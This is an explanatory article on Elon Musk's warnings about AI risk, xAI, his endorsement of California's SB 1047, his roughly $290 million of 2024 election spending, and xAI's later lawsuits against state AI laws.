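# Elon Musk's 2024 election spending and Musk's positions on AI regulation

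## Musk's warnings about AI, the founding of xAI and the endorsement of SB 1047

Elon Musk is an American businessman and the richest person in the world. He runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and owns the social network X, formerly Twitter. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI, which later built the chatbot ChatGPT. In 2023 he started a competitor, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI that July. For more than a decade Musk has warned that AI could destroy humanity and has asked governments to regulate it. In 2024 he also became the largest known donor in the US election, spending between $250 million and $290 million, depending on the count, to elect Donald Trump and other Republicans, who promised lighter AI rules. That August, when he was already spending on the election, he endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that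 would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Whether his spending was consistent with his stated views depends in part on how firm those views were and what he had done about them before Trump took office.

### The warnings

Musk gave his best-known early warning on 24 October 2014, when he answered an audience question at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported his guess that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". People mostly remember his next line, about AI developers "summoning the demon" in the belief that they can control it. CSER, a research centre on existential risk at the University of Cambridge, published a longer extract in which Musk also said he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", at the national and perhaps the international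 level.

In July 2017 Musk told the National Governors Association that AI was the greatest risk facing civilization and asked for swift government intervention, according to Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*. He argued that regulators usually act after something has gone wrong, which is tolerable with cars, aircraft or drugs because each failure harms a limited number of people. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, quotes him contrasting these harms with AI, which he said endangers society as a whole. Futurism's *Elon Musk* (2017) records his warning that by the time governments react, "it's too late". Within two months he had also posted that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea" and that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause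 of a third world war.

The most specific demand Musk signed before SB 1047 was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It also proposed rules to follow, including independent audits, liability for harm and oversight of large pools of computing power, and versions of all three appeared in SB 1047 a year later.

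At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in March 2024, Musk estimated the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10 or 20 percent, and added that a good outcome was still more likely. Taken at face value, that is a risk no regulator would accept from an aircraft or a drug, which he had used as comparisons in 2017.

### OpenAI

Musk has always described OpenAI as a product of the same fear. He co-founded it because he worried that Google would develop powerful AI and that other billionaires would control it, according to an account on the website of Encode AI, an advocacy group. Musk says the decisive moment was an argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about a possibly sentient machine.

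Musk played a large part in OpenAI at first, but he gave it less money than he had promised. He said he would commit up to a billion dollars and gave $38 million, as he conceded under oath in spring 2026 at the trial of his lawsuit over OpenAI's change from non-profit to for-profit. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), reporting live from the courtroom for The Verge, describe emails from before his departure in 2018 showing that Musk had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google's laboratory DeepMind and meant to try through Tesla instead. He had also asked for initial control of a for-profit OpenAI, which he called standard practice. The jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026). The trial is relevant here because opposing lawyers questioned him under oath about his record on safety.

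### Building what he warned against

Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, less than four months after the pause letter. Two days later he explained his reasoning in a long audio talk on Twitter (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a human in every domain, "inevitable", and argued that anyone who cares how it turns out has to help build it, because spectators have no say. He also thought it would be bad for one company to hold the technology alone, which was a reason to add another builder. He said the safest system to build would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, because such a superintelligence would find a universe with humans in it more interesting than one without.

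The last step is the weakest. Shin pointed out that being interesting to a powerful mind is a poor guarantee of being treated well by it, and cited a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer keeps five humans alive in order to torture them. (One could make the point without fiction. Biologists find mice very interesting.)

The case for starting another AI company is more serious, but it conflicts with the letter Musk had signed in March. *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, a forum post that reproduces xAI's summary of the talk, reports Musk's argument that competition keeps companies honest. The letter described competition between laboratories as an "out-of-control race" and the source of the danger. Musk's argument could also justify founding new companies indefinitely. OpenAI was supposed to be a counterweight to Google, and eight years later xAI was supposed to be a counterweight to OpenAI, and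 each added another company to the race. *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* (McBride and Metz, 2023) quotes Musk as saying that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

Someone can consistently want every laboratory to stop and, if none will, prefer to be among the builders. The dates make this defence harder to use for Musk, however. He incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the pause letter, so he was not reacting to the letter's failure. (Lopatto and Robertson's courtroom notes have the order reversed.) A six-month halt to models beyond GPT-4 would also not have held back a company with no model, and would have given it time to catch up. At the trial, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed the new company when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter"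 with hundreds of other signatories. That description is fair, but it is a strange way to talk about the most concrete safety demand he had made up to then.

Savitt built much of his cross-examination around this pattern. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), the implication was that Musk's safety concerns seemed to sharpen "whenever someone else had the wheel". Musk had testified that keeping AI from killing everyone meant keeping it away from people trying to make money on it, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Savitt's job was to discredit Musk, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, made a similar observation with the jury out of the room. Ortutay's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyers wanted to raise the risk of human extinction, she told them that their client, "despite these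 risks", was creating a company "in the exact same space". She was ruling on what evidence to admit and made no finding about Musk's motives.

In the July 2023 talk, Musk also made his most practical statement on regulation from those years, and it was milder than his warnings would suggest. He agreed that AI needed oversight. But according to xAI's summary, he thought a rule should go ahead if all or most of the parties agreed to it, and that it should not slow development for long, although "a little bit" of slowing was acceptable for safety.

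### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to deal with mass harm from the most capable models. He left discrimination, deepfakes and similar problems to other bills. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds each year, while the dollar amounts would have stayed in the law and risen with inflation.

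The duties all referred to "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person; and other harms of comparable gravity. The main obligations on a developer were these:

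- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. It had to publish a redacted copy.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.
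- It had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.
- It could not silence or punish employees or contractors who took concerns about critical harm to the authorities.

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill in civil court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or put the public in imminent danger, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The court could also have awarded damages and issued injunctions.

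The bill passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in May 2024, and most of the dispute over it came afterwards. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) lists as supporters Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and the youth group Encode Justice, a co-sponsor. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and the researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed it. The opponents' better arguments were that the text was vague and that, by regulating models instead of uses, it would leave developers liable for what customers did with a model after modifying it. They thought this would discourage developers from releasing models openly and leave the field to a few rich companies. The bill partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but developers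 still had to take reasonable care over modified versions.

Wiener scaled back the bill during the summer. He dropped criminal penalties for perjury and a planned oversight body, according to Quartz, though the final text still created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations. Anthropic, an AI developer that had proposed many of the changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI remained opposed, Google and Meta had concerns, and Democratic members of Congress Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna publicly opposed the bill.

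### The endorsement

On 26 August 2024, two days before the State Assembly passed SB 1047, Musk wrote on X, "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," but added that, "all things considered", California "should probably pass" the bill. He said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, just as society regulates any technology that is a potential risk to the public. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, treated the post as powerful support at a critical moment. It was unusual for the head of an AI company to back a law that most of the industry opposed.

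The claim of 20 years of advocacy is poorly supported. It would mean Musk began in 2004 or earlier, but the earliest call for regulation described above is from his 2014 remarks at MIT, where he spoke of an opinion he was still moving towards. The evidence supports ten years of public advocacy, which is still longer than almost anyone else in the industry can show. Musk also testified in 2026 that he had raised the danger with President Obama in 2015. Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. When Savitt asked whether he had ever posted about AI regulation, Musk could not say off the top of his head, although he had done so in his SB 1047 post.

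Hetzner and Quartz mention no action beyond the post, such as a letter to the legislature, testimony or lobbying by xAI. Both wrote within days of the post, so their reports cannot rule out that Musk or xAI approached Newsom in the month before the governor decided. Anthropic's part in the bill shows what a company could do to shape the outcome, and Anthropic was less sure of its support than one would expect Musk to be, given his warnings.

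The bill would soon have applied to xAI as well as its competitors. It is still reasonable to suspect that Musk's post was meant to slow those competitors down, since he had filed his second lawsuit against OpenAI that same month, OpenAI opposed the bill, and xAI was behind. A single month's training on hardware xAI already had would have put it over both of the bill's thresholds, for computing and cost. Musk had announced in July that xAI's new computing cluster in Memphis held 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and if a training run achieved 40 percent of that, the cluster would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, a low price for 2024, the run would cost about $140 million.

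Any uneven burden from SB 1047 would probably have fallen more heavily on xAI than on OpenAI or Google. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argued at the time that most companies were already doing safety tests to comply with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. OpenAI and Google therefore had many of the necessary processes in place, while xAI was a year old and had fewer people to spare for audits and protocols. The theory that Musk endorsed the bill to sabotage OpenAI only works if he expected xAI to escape the requirements or meet them more easily than OpenAI, and no account of the endorsement gives a reason to think he did.

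A weaker version of the theory remains plausible. The post took little effort and put Musk on the side of safety in a dispute where OpenAI was on the other side, an advantage he could enjoy whether or not the bill became law. But a man determined to hobble his rivals would presumably have done more than post once, and so would a man who thought there was a 10 or 20 percent chance of extinction. Still, the endorsement went further than his position in July 2023, when he proposed that all or most parties should agree to a rule, a test SB 1047 would have failed.

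Hendrycks may be part of the explanation. He was an adviser to xAI from its launch, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was among the groups behind the bill. There is no evidence that he persuaded Musk, but his role makes it hard to believe that Musk backed the bill without knowing it would apply to xAI. Hendrycks also argued that the bill would write testing into law, whereas an executive order was "rescindable by some future administration". That argument looks more important in hindsight, and Musk was by then spending money to elect that administration.

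### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to thresholds based on size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. The first objection supports a broader law and the second a narrower one. Newsom accepted the main premise of the bill's supporters, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he acknowledged that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

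TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported that Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. The state would instead convene experts, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, to work out "guardrails". The veto left Biden's executive order as the main American rule aimed at the largest models, and the winner of the November election could cancel it.

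## What Musk spent on the 2024 election and what the money was for

By the time of Newsom's veto, Musk had given $74.95 million to help elect Donald Trump, who had promised to cancel Biden's order. The money went to America PAC, a political committee that Musk and his allies had set up that spring. America PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2024) for the third quarter lists seven payments from him between 3 July and 5 September. By 26 August, when he posted his endorsement of the bill, he had given $44.95 million, including $15 million six days earlier. America PAC did not file the report until 15 October, three weeks before the election, so voters could not have looked up these payments before then.

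### How a super PAC came to run Trump's canvassing

America PAC is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. In 2024 an individual could give a federal candidate only $3,300 per election. That limit doesn't apply to super PACs because they are supposed to act independently of campaigns. If a super PAC plans its spending with a campaign, the law ordinarily treats the spending as a contribution to the campaign, and the limit applies. Campaign Legal Center's *New Lawsuit Challenges Illegal FEC Opinion That Greenlights Coordinated Spending on Canvassing* traces the independence requirement to the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which held that independence guards against corruption.

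Independence also makes it awkward for a super PAC to run a field operation, because its canvassers cannot freely consult the campaign they support. Florida governor Ron DeSantis relied on a super PAC, Never Back Down, for field work in the 2024 Republican primary. The group spent $130 million, and DeSantis lost heavily to Trump in Iowa. *Elon Musk's PAC spent an estimated $200 million to help elect Trump* (Merica, 2024) describes persistent worry inside the DeSantis campaign about how it could legally work with the group.

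On 20 March 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency to which federal campaigns and committees report their money, removed most of that worry. The question came from Texas Majority PAC, a group that works to elect Democrats. It wanted to pay canvassers to carry leaflets and scripts about federal candidates from door to door, after consulting those candidates. In the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2024-01* (2024), the commissioners found that such canvassing fell between two rules:

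- The rule on "coordinated communications" covers broadcasts and "public communications" such as newspaper advertisements, mass mailings and phone banks. The FEC reasoned that public advertising typically means paying for access to an audience someone else has assembled. A committee that picks the addresses itself is not doing that.
- The rule on "coordinated expenditures" covers other spending planned with a campaign, but only if it is "not made for communications". Talking to a voter on a doorstep is a communication.

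So neither rule covered canvassing, because the first applied only to public communications and the second did not apply to communications. A group that gave a campaign its canvassing data for less than the market price would still be making a contribution. The ruling also did not cover republishing a campaign's own material, which was not part of the Texas plan. Butterfield (2024), of the Democratic group Priorities USA Action, complained to the FEC that America PAC had republished such material in July by running a Trump campaign video, almost unchanged, as an advertisement on Google and Meta.

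James Blair, the Trump campaign's political director, handled relations with America PAC and similar groups. He told Merica that the ruling allowed "a much more direct line of communication regarding canvassing". The campaign then spent what it saved on national advertising and on reaching Black and Latino men. Musk's canvassers therefore helped Trump beyond the votes they brought in, because they freed money that the campaign had raised under the contribution limits. This is also the best argument against the ruling, since a campaign that can leave its door-knocking to a billionaire has received something valuable from him, whatever the regulations call it. Campaign Legal Center announced in *CLC, CREW Sue Federal Election Commission to Strike Down Unlawful Advisory Opinion* (2026) that it and another watchdog group had sued on 6 May 2026 to overturn the ruling.

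America PAC registered with the FEC on 22 May 2024, the date that both Butterfield and Holman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, give in their complaints. By the end of June it had raised $8.75 million, none of it from Musk, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2024) for the second quarter. The donors included Douglas Leone and Shaun Maguire of the venture capital firm Sequoia, a company belonging to the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and the cryptocurrency investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss. Musk gave his first $5 million on 3 July, which kept his name out of the report due that month. He endorsed Trump ten days later, after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally. Some accounts date the PAC from July, when the public learned of Musk's part in it, and *Trump and giveaways* (Kim and Pereira, 2024) wrongly puts its creation after the endorsement.

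### Why the totals differ

Musk had given America PAC about $238.5 million by 25 November, according to the PAC's FEC filing (Shaw and Moore, 2024, *Elon Musk Spent Over a Quarter Billion to Elect Trump*). In July he had denied press reports that he would give $45 million a month, but he ended up giving about $50 million a month.

Published totals differ. Bloomberg's *The World's Richest Man Is Now America's Biggest Political Donor* (2024) put his giving at $274 million or more. CBS News' *Elon Musk spends $277 million to back Trump and Republican candidates* used the same December filings. After the year-end filings came out, the Washington Post's *Elon Musk donated $288 million in 2024 election, final tally shows* raised the total. None of the three showed the full addition, but adding up the known gifts in order reproduces each total. The smaller gifts in the fifth row come from Beihl's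 *Elon Musk Spent Over a Quarter Billion Dollars in the 2024 Election* (2025).

| Recipient | Gift ($ million) | Running total ($ million) | Published total it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| America PAC, up to 25 November | 238.5 | 238.5 | |
| RBG PAC | 20.5 | 259.0 | |
| Senate Leadership Fund and Sentinel Action Fund | 12.3 | 271.3 | |
| MAHA Alliance | 3.0 | 274.3 | Bloomberg, 274 |
| Early Vote Action PAC, Trump 47 Committee and Hispanic Leadership Alliance | 2.8 | 277.1 | CBS News, 277 |
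| America PAC, 31 December | 11.2 | 288.3 | Thadani and colleagues, 288 |

The lowest reported figure, from The Hill's *Musk spent at least $250M to help elect Trump, filings show*, is a minimum, since the three gifts in that article add up to about $262 million. The highest figures are two or three million dollars above the table's total. *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*, by Wright and Leeds-Matthews, gives one of them, and *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*, by Meyers, gives the other, a $291 million count from the campaign-finance tracker OpenSecrets. Musk also wrote $10,000 cheques to dozens of state Republican parties, but fifty of those add up to only half a million dollars. The rest of the gap is unexplained but too small to matter here.

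A bigger source of confusion is that some reports count what Musk gave and others count what America PAC spent. According to the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025), America PAC took in $263.5 million in 2023 and 2024 and paid out $261.3 million, including $173.7 million in independent expenditures, meaning spending that openly urges people to vote for or against a candidate. Musk supplied about 95 percent of the PAC's income. The next-largest known donor in the election, the investor Timothy Mellon, gave $197 million in all. America PAC was the fifth-largest super PAC by receipts in the FEC's *PAC Table 12a* (2025). Another pro-Trump group, Make America Great Again Inc., raised $410.5 million.

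These totals leave out dark money, which is political spending through non-profit groups that need not name their donors. Musk reportedly began giving to one of them, Building America's Future, in 2022, two years before he endorsed Trump. In 2024 the group set up Progress 2028, a website and advertising campaign that posed as a left-wing agenda backed by Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent. It was also the sole funder of a super PAC that attacked Harris as pro-Israel in Michigan and as pro-Palestinian in Pennsylvania. Nobody outside the group can say how much of this Musk paid for, but if he gave it anything in the 2023–2024 election cycle, his true total is higher than $291 million. The canvassing ruling let more spending go unreported. Campaign Legal Center notes that Turning Point Action, a non-profit that coordinated with the Trump campaign, reported none of its door-knocking operation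 to the FEC, although it cost over $100 million.

### What the money bought

America PAC focused on people who lean Republican but often do not vote. Bloomberg found that it spent $86 million on canvassing. It also used mail, phone calls, text messages and advertisements on Facebook and Google. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the digital advertisements targeted young men, to offset Harris's lead among women. The PAC also worked in swing districts to help Republicans win the House.

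The quality of the canvassing is in doubt. Merica cites Guardian reporting that paid canvassers had often claimed to visit doors they had not, and Wired reporting that some rode in the back of a rented van and faced threats over quotas they could not meet. In Arizona and Nevada, America PAC's own data reportedly flagged 20 to 25 percent of door-knocks as potentially fraudulent.

RBG PAC, named after Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late Supreme Court justice who supported abortion rights, focused on abortion. Its advertisements suggested that she and Trump agreed on the issue because both opposed a national ban. Her granddaughter called this an affront to Ginsburg's legacy. The group registered on 16 October, late enough that it did not have to name its donors before the election. Musk, its only donor, gave the $20.5 million on 24 October. MAHA Alliance spent its money trying to persuade supporters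 of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had dropped out of the race, to vote for Trump.

America PAC's petition attracted the most attention. It asked registered voters in seven battleground states to support free speech and the right to bear arms, and the PAC paid signers $47 for each registered voter they referred, with higher rates in some states. On 19 October Musk added a daily $1 million prize for one signer. He covered the cost through his company United States of America Inc., in two payments of about $40.5 million and $11.2 million. America PAC listed 18 payments of $1 million, which leaves about $34 million for the smaller rewards. Signers had to give their contact details, so Musk was paying for a list of voters as well as for publicity.

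Federal law forbids paying people to register to vote, and only registered voters could take part. Holman filed a complaint with the FEC, and the Justice Department warned America PAC that the payments might be illegal. Philadelphia's district attorney, Larry Krasner, sued under state law, calling the prize an unlawful lottery. America PAC argued that it was not a lottery. Musk had promised to choose winners at random, but his lawyers told the court that America PAC picked them for their personal stories and hired them as spokespeople. The judge, Angelo Foglietta, refused to stop the payments. Several participants then sued Musk for advertising a lottery that his lawyers said did not exist.

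### Whether it decided the election

In June 2025, after falling out with Trump, Musk wrote on X, "Without me, Trump would have lost the election," and added that Democrats would have won the House. Merica credits America PAC's door-knocking with helping to raise turnout in rural parts of the battleground states. Turnout did rise there, but nobody can tell how much the canvassers contributed without a comparison to similar places they skipped.

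Harris would have won with Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, which she lost by about 120,000, 80,000 and 29,000 votes. For Musk to be right about the presidency, his efforts must have added a net 230,000 votes for Trump in those three states, out of roughly 16 million cast. That is possible, but between 2020 and 2024 the national margin moved about six points towards Trump, while Pennsylvania's moved about three and Wisconsin's less than two. If Musk's canvassers had been decisive, the states where they worked should have moved more than the rest of the country, not less. Harris spent most heavily in the same states, so the comparison does not show that the canvassing failed, but it does suggest that most of Trump's gains came from something happening nationwide.

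Musk's claim about the House is easier to believe. Republicans won it by 220 seats to 215, and about 7,300 votes across the three closest districts would have reversed the result. He could also cite help that FEC totals leave out, such as his rallies with Trump and his ownership of X, where he had ended many of the rules that had hampered Trump. The election was close enough that nobody can disprove a large contributor's claim to have made the difference for Trump's side.

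### Musk's reasons and the Republican position on AI

As late as March 2024, Musk said he would not donate to either candidate. After he changed his mind, the reasons he gave were mostly unrelated to AI. Axios' *Meet the billionaires funneling millions into the 2024 race* (2024) describes him using X to echo Republican anxieties about immigration and transgender issues. He also campaigned against government waste and overregulation, and Trump promised to put him in charge of a commission on government efficiency. Fortune (2024) reports that he described America PAC as a group for common-sense, centrist values. Its advertisements were more partisan, warning that if people stayed at home "Kamala and the crazies will win".

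None of the messages that reporters quote from America PAC, RBG PAC or MAHA Alliance mentions AI. Musk did discuss it in an October interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, but he was talking about OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024), he said that someone untrustworthy should not control the world's most powerful AI. That objection to who controls the technology is not a reason to prefer one presidential candidate over the other. His companies had more obvious interests in the result, since SpaceX depends on NASA contracts and Tesla wanted federal approval for self-driving cars.

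The Republican Party's position on AI was the opposite of the one Musk took in August. Its platform, adopted on 15 July, promised to repeal Biden's executive order as a "dangerous" obstacle to innovation and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The order required companies training the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and the platform named no safety rule to replace it. Musk had given $10 million by that day and gave America PAC nearly $240 million more afterwards. None of the coverage of his campaign spending mentions him objecting to the pledge. Perhaps he thought the order was useless, or that AI mattered less in this election than immigration, though the second would be a strange judgement for someone with his view of AI's dangers.

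Some technology investors did give AI policy as a reason for backing Trump. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz, said in a July 2024 podcast that the Biden administration's approach to AI was among their objections to it, along with its policies on cryptocurrency and tax. Meyers notes that most of their own political money went to a cryptocurrency group that backed candidates of both parties. Andreessen and Horowitz wanted fewer rules on AI, and Musk had disagreed with them over SB 1047, but he spent money to elect Trump, as they wanted.

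### The hope that Musk would argue for safety

After the election, some advocates of AI regulation thought Musk's money might still help them. The most prominent was Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. When the journalist Parmy Olson asked him at a conference whether Musk's views could shape Trump's approach to AI, he answered "I hope so", according to Nextgov's *What Trump 2.0 means for tech and AI regulation* (2024). *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* (Davies, 2024) reports that Tegmark suggested Musk's influence could lead to more safety standards. Tegmark had reason to think Musk was sincere, since Musk had given his institute $10 million in 2015 and later signed its pause letter.

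An opinion column in the Anchorage Daily News (2024) based its case on Musk's character. It called him possibly "a thin-skinned narcissist" but also a purist who would put ideology and ego ahead of his financial interests, as he had when he bought Twitter. The purchase only partly supports that case. It showed that Musk would lose money for a cause, but the cause was free speech as he understood it, and he and Trump already agreed on that. On AI safety, he would have had to tell Trump something Trump did not want to hear.

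The Center for AI Policy's *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* called Musk an "important exception" among the people around Trump, citing his endorsement of SB 1047. But Axios noted that campaigners against "woke" AI also counted Musk as an ally and wanted him to help remove guardrails. In Fortune (2024), the policy consultant Chloe Autio wondered how so many powerful men with egos would settle their differences, though the experts Fortune consulted agreed that Trump would repeal Biden's order. There is no report that Musk asked for any commitment on AI before he gave the money. After the election, his influence on AI policy depended on his access to Trump and the prospect of further donations.

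## Musk, xAI and AI rules under Trump, January 2025 to June 2026

Trump repealed Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The order had relied heavily on voluntary commitments, and Pigman (2026) describes it in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* as a light-touch approach that many experts already thought too weak. The repeal still freed xAI and its competitors from the duty to share safety test results with the government.

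Some government testing of AI models survived because it was voluntary. In August 2024, the month Musk endorsed SB 1047, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let a federal office test their models. Trump's officials kept the office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and renegotiated the agreements to suit their priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

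Republicans then proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which 40 state attorneys general opposed, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The Senate struck it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Musk, who had left his post as a government adviser at the end of May, campaigned loudly against the budget bill, chiefly because it would add to the national debt. On 11 December Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order named only one state law, Colorado's, and xAI sued to block that law within four months.

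### The line xAI drew in Europe

One defense of Musk's record in these months is that he supports catastrophic-risk rules, which aim to prevent mass harm from the most capable models, but opposes rules on discrimination, content or training data. SB 1047 was a catastrophic-risk bill, so on this view he could endorse it and fight most other AI laws without contradicting himself.

xAI drew much the same line in July 2025, when the European Union asked AI companies to sign a voluntary code of practice. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the makers of the most advanced models. Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes the company as saying that it "supports AI safety" and would sign that chapter. It called other parts of the code and of the EU's AI Act "profoundly detrimental to innovation"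 and the copyright provisions an over-reach. European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and names xAI separately as having signed the one chapter.

Signing added little to xAI's obligations. The AI Act imposes safety duties on the most advanced models whether or not their makers sign, and the code only gives them an accepted way to show that they comply. xAI must also meet the Act's transparency and copyright requirements, and prove by other means that it does. Still, Meta refused to sign anything, so xAI did have a choice, and it chose what one would expect if the defence were right.

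### California's training-data law

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed a much smaller bill, AB 2013. It requires companies that make generative AI to publish a summary of the datasets they used to train it. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argued that its datasets and the ways it uses them are valuable because competitors don't know about them.

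In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to prove that the law violated its free-speech rights or was otherwise unconstitutional (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). xAI appealed and told the higher court that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, which have their own trade secrets, were meanwhile working to comply, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law.

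The suit looks like an ordinary attempt by a company to protect its commercial interests. It doesn't count against Musk's views on catastrophe, because a summary of training data would do very little to prevent one.

### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that make or substantially influence "consequential decisions" about people, including decisions on jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance and health care. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in outcome as well as deliberate bias. They had to tell customers and the public how they managed the risk, and tell the state's attorney general within 90 days if they learned that a system had probably discriminated. Each violation could cost $20,000. Businesses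 using the systems had further duties, such as impact assessments.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law had taken effect. Its main argument, in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), goes roughly as follows:

- A developer makes value judgements at every stage of building a model, from choosing the training data to writing the standing instructions that the model receives with each query.
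- These are editorial decisions, and the First Amendment protects them.
- Colorado forbade unequal outcomes in general but exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and so took a side in a political dispute.
- To comply, xAI would have to change Grok's answers to fit the state's side, which amounts to compelled speech.

The company also argued that the law was vague, that it denied people equal protection, and that it regulated business conducted entirely outside Colorado.

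The free-speech argument is easier to accept for a chatbot discussing politics than for software ranking loan applicants, and the law was about the second. xAI's examples of bias in competing models are mostly of the first sort. They include Google's Gemini drawing popes "in a variety of ethnicities and genders" and several chatbots' answers on gun control. In another, a blogger asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to get petrol for a car. Only Grok answered "Drive", and xAI suggests that the others suffer from "some form of eco-bias". (A model that sends a driver on foot to refuel a car may have a simpler problem.)

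Musk may nonetheless regard this suit as part of his case for AI safety, which would make it consistent with his earlier statements. In 2023 he said that the safest AI would be a truth-seeking one, and xAI's complaint opens with a warning that whoever controls the dominant models can "quietly alter what counts as" truth. If he believes that, he would consider a law that pushes models to shade their answers dangerous.

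But some of xAI's arguments would apply far beyond discrimination law. The company counts guardrails among a developer's value judgements, and one of its examples is a filter that checks whether an answer contains instructions for building a weapon of mass destruction. If a court accepted the broadest version of the argument, a state that required such a filter would have to defend it as a restriction on speech. The state could probably do so, given what is at stake, and much of SB 1047 concerned security and shutdown procedures, which are harder to describe as speech. Even so, developers would have a new legal argument against any similar bill.

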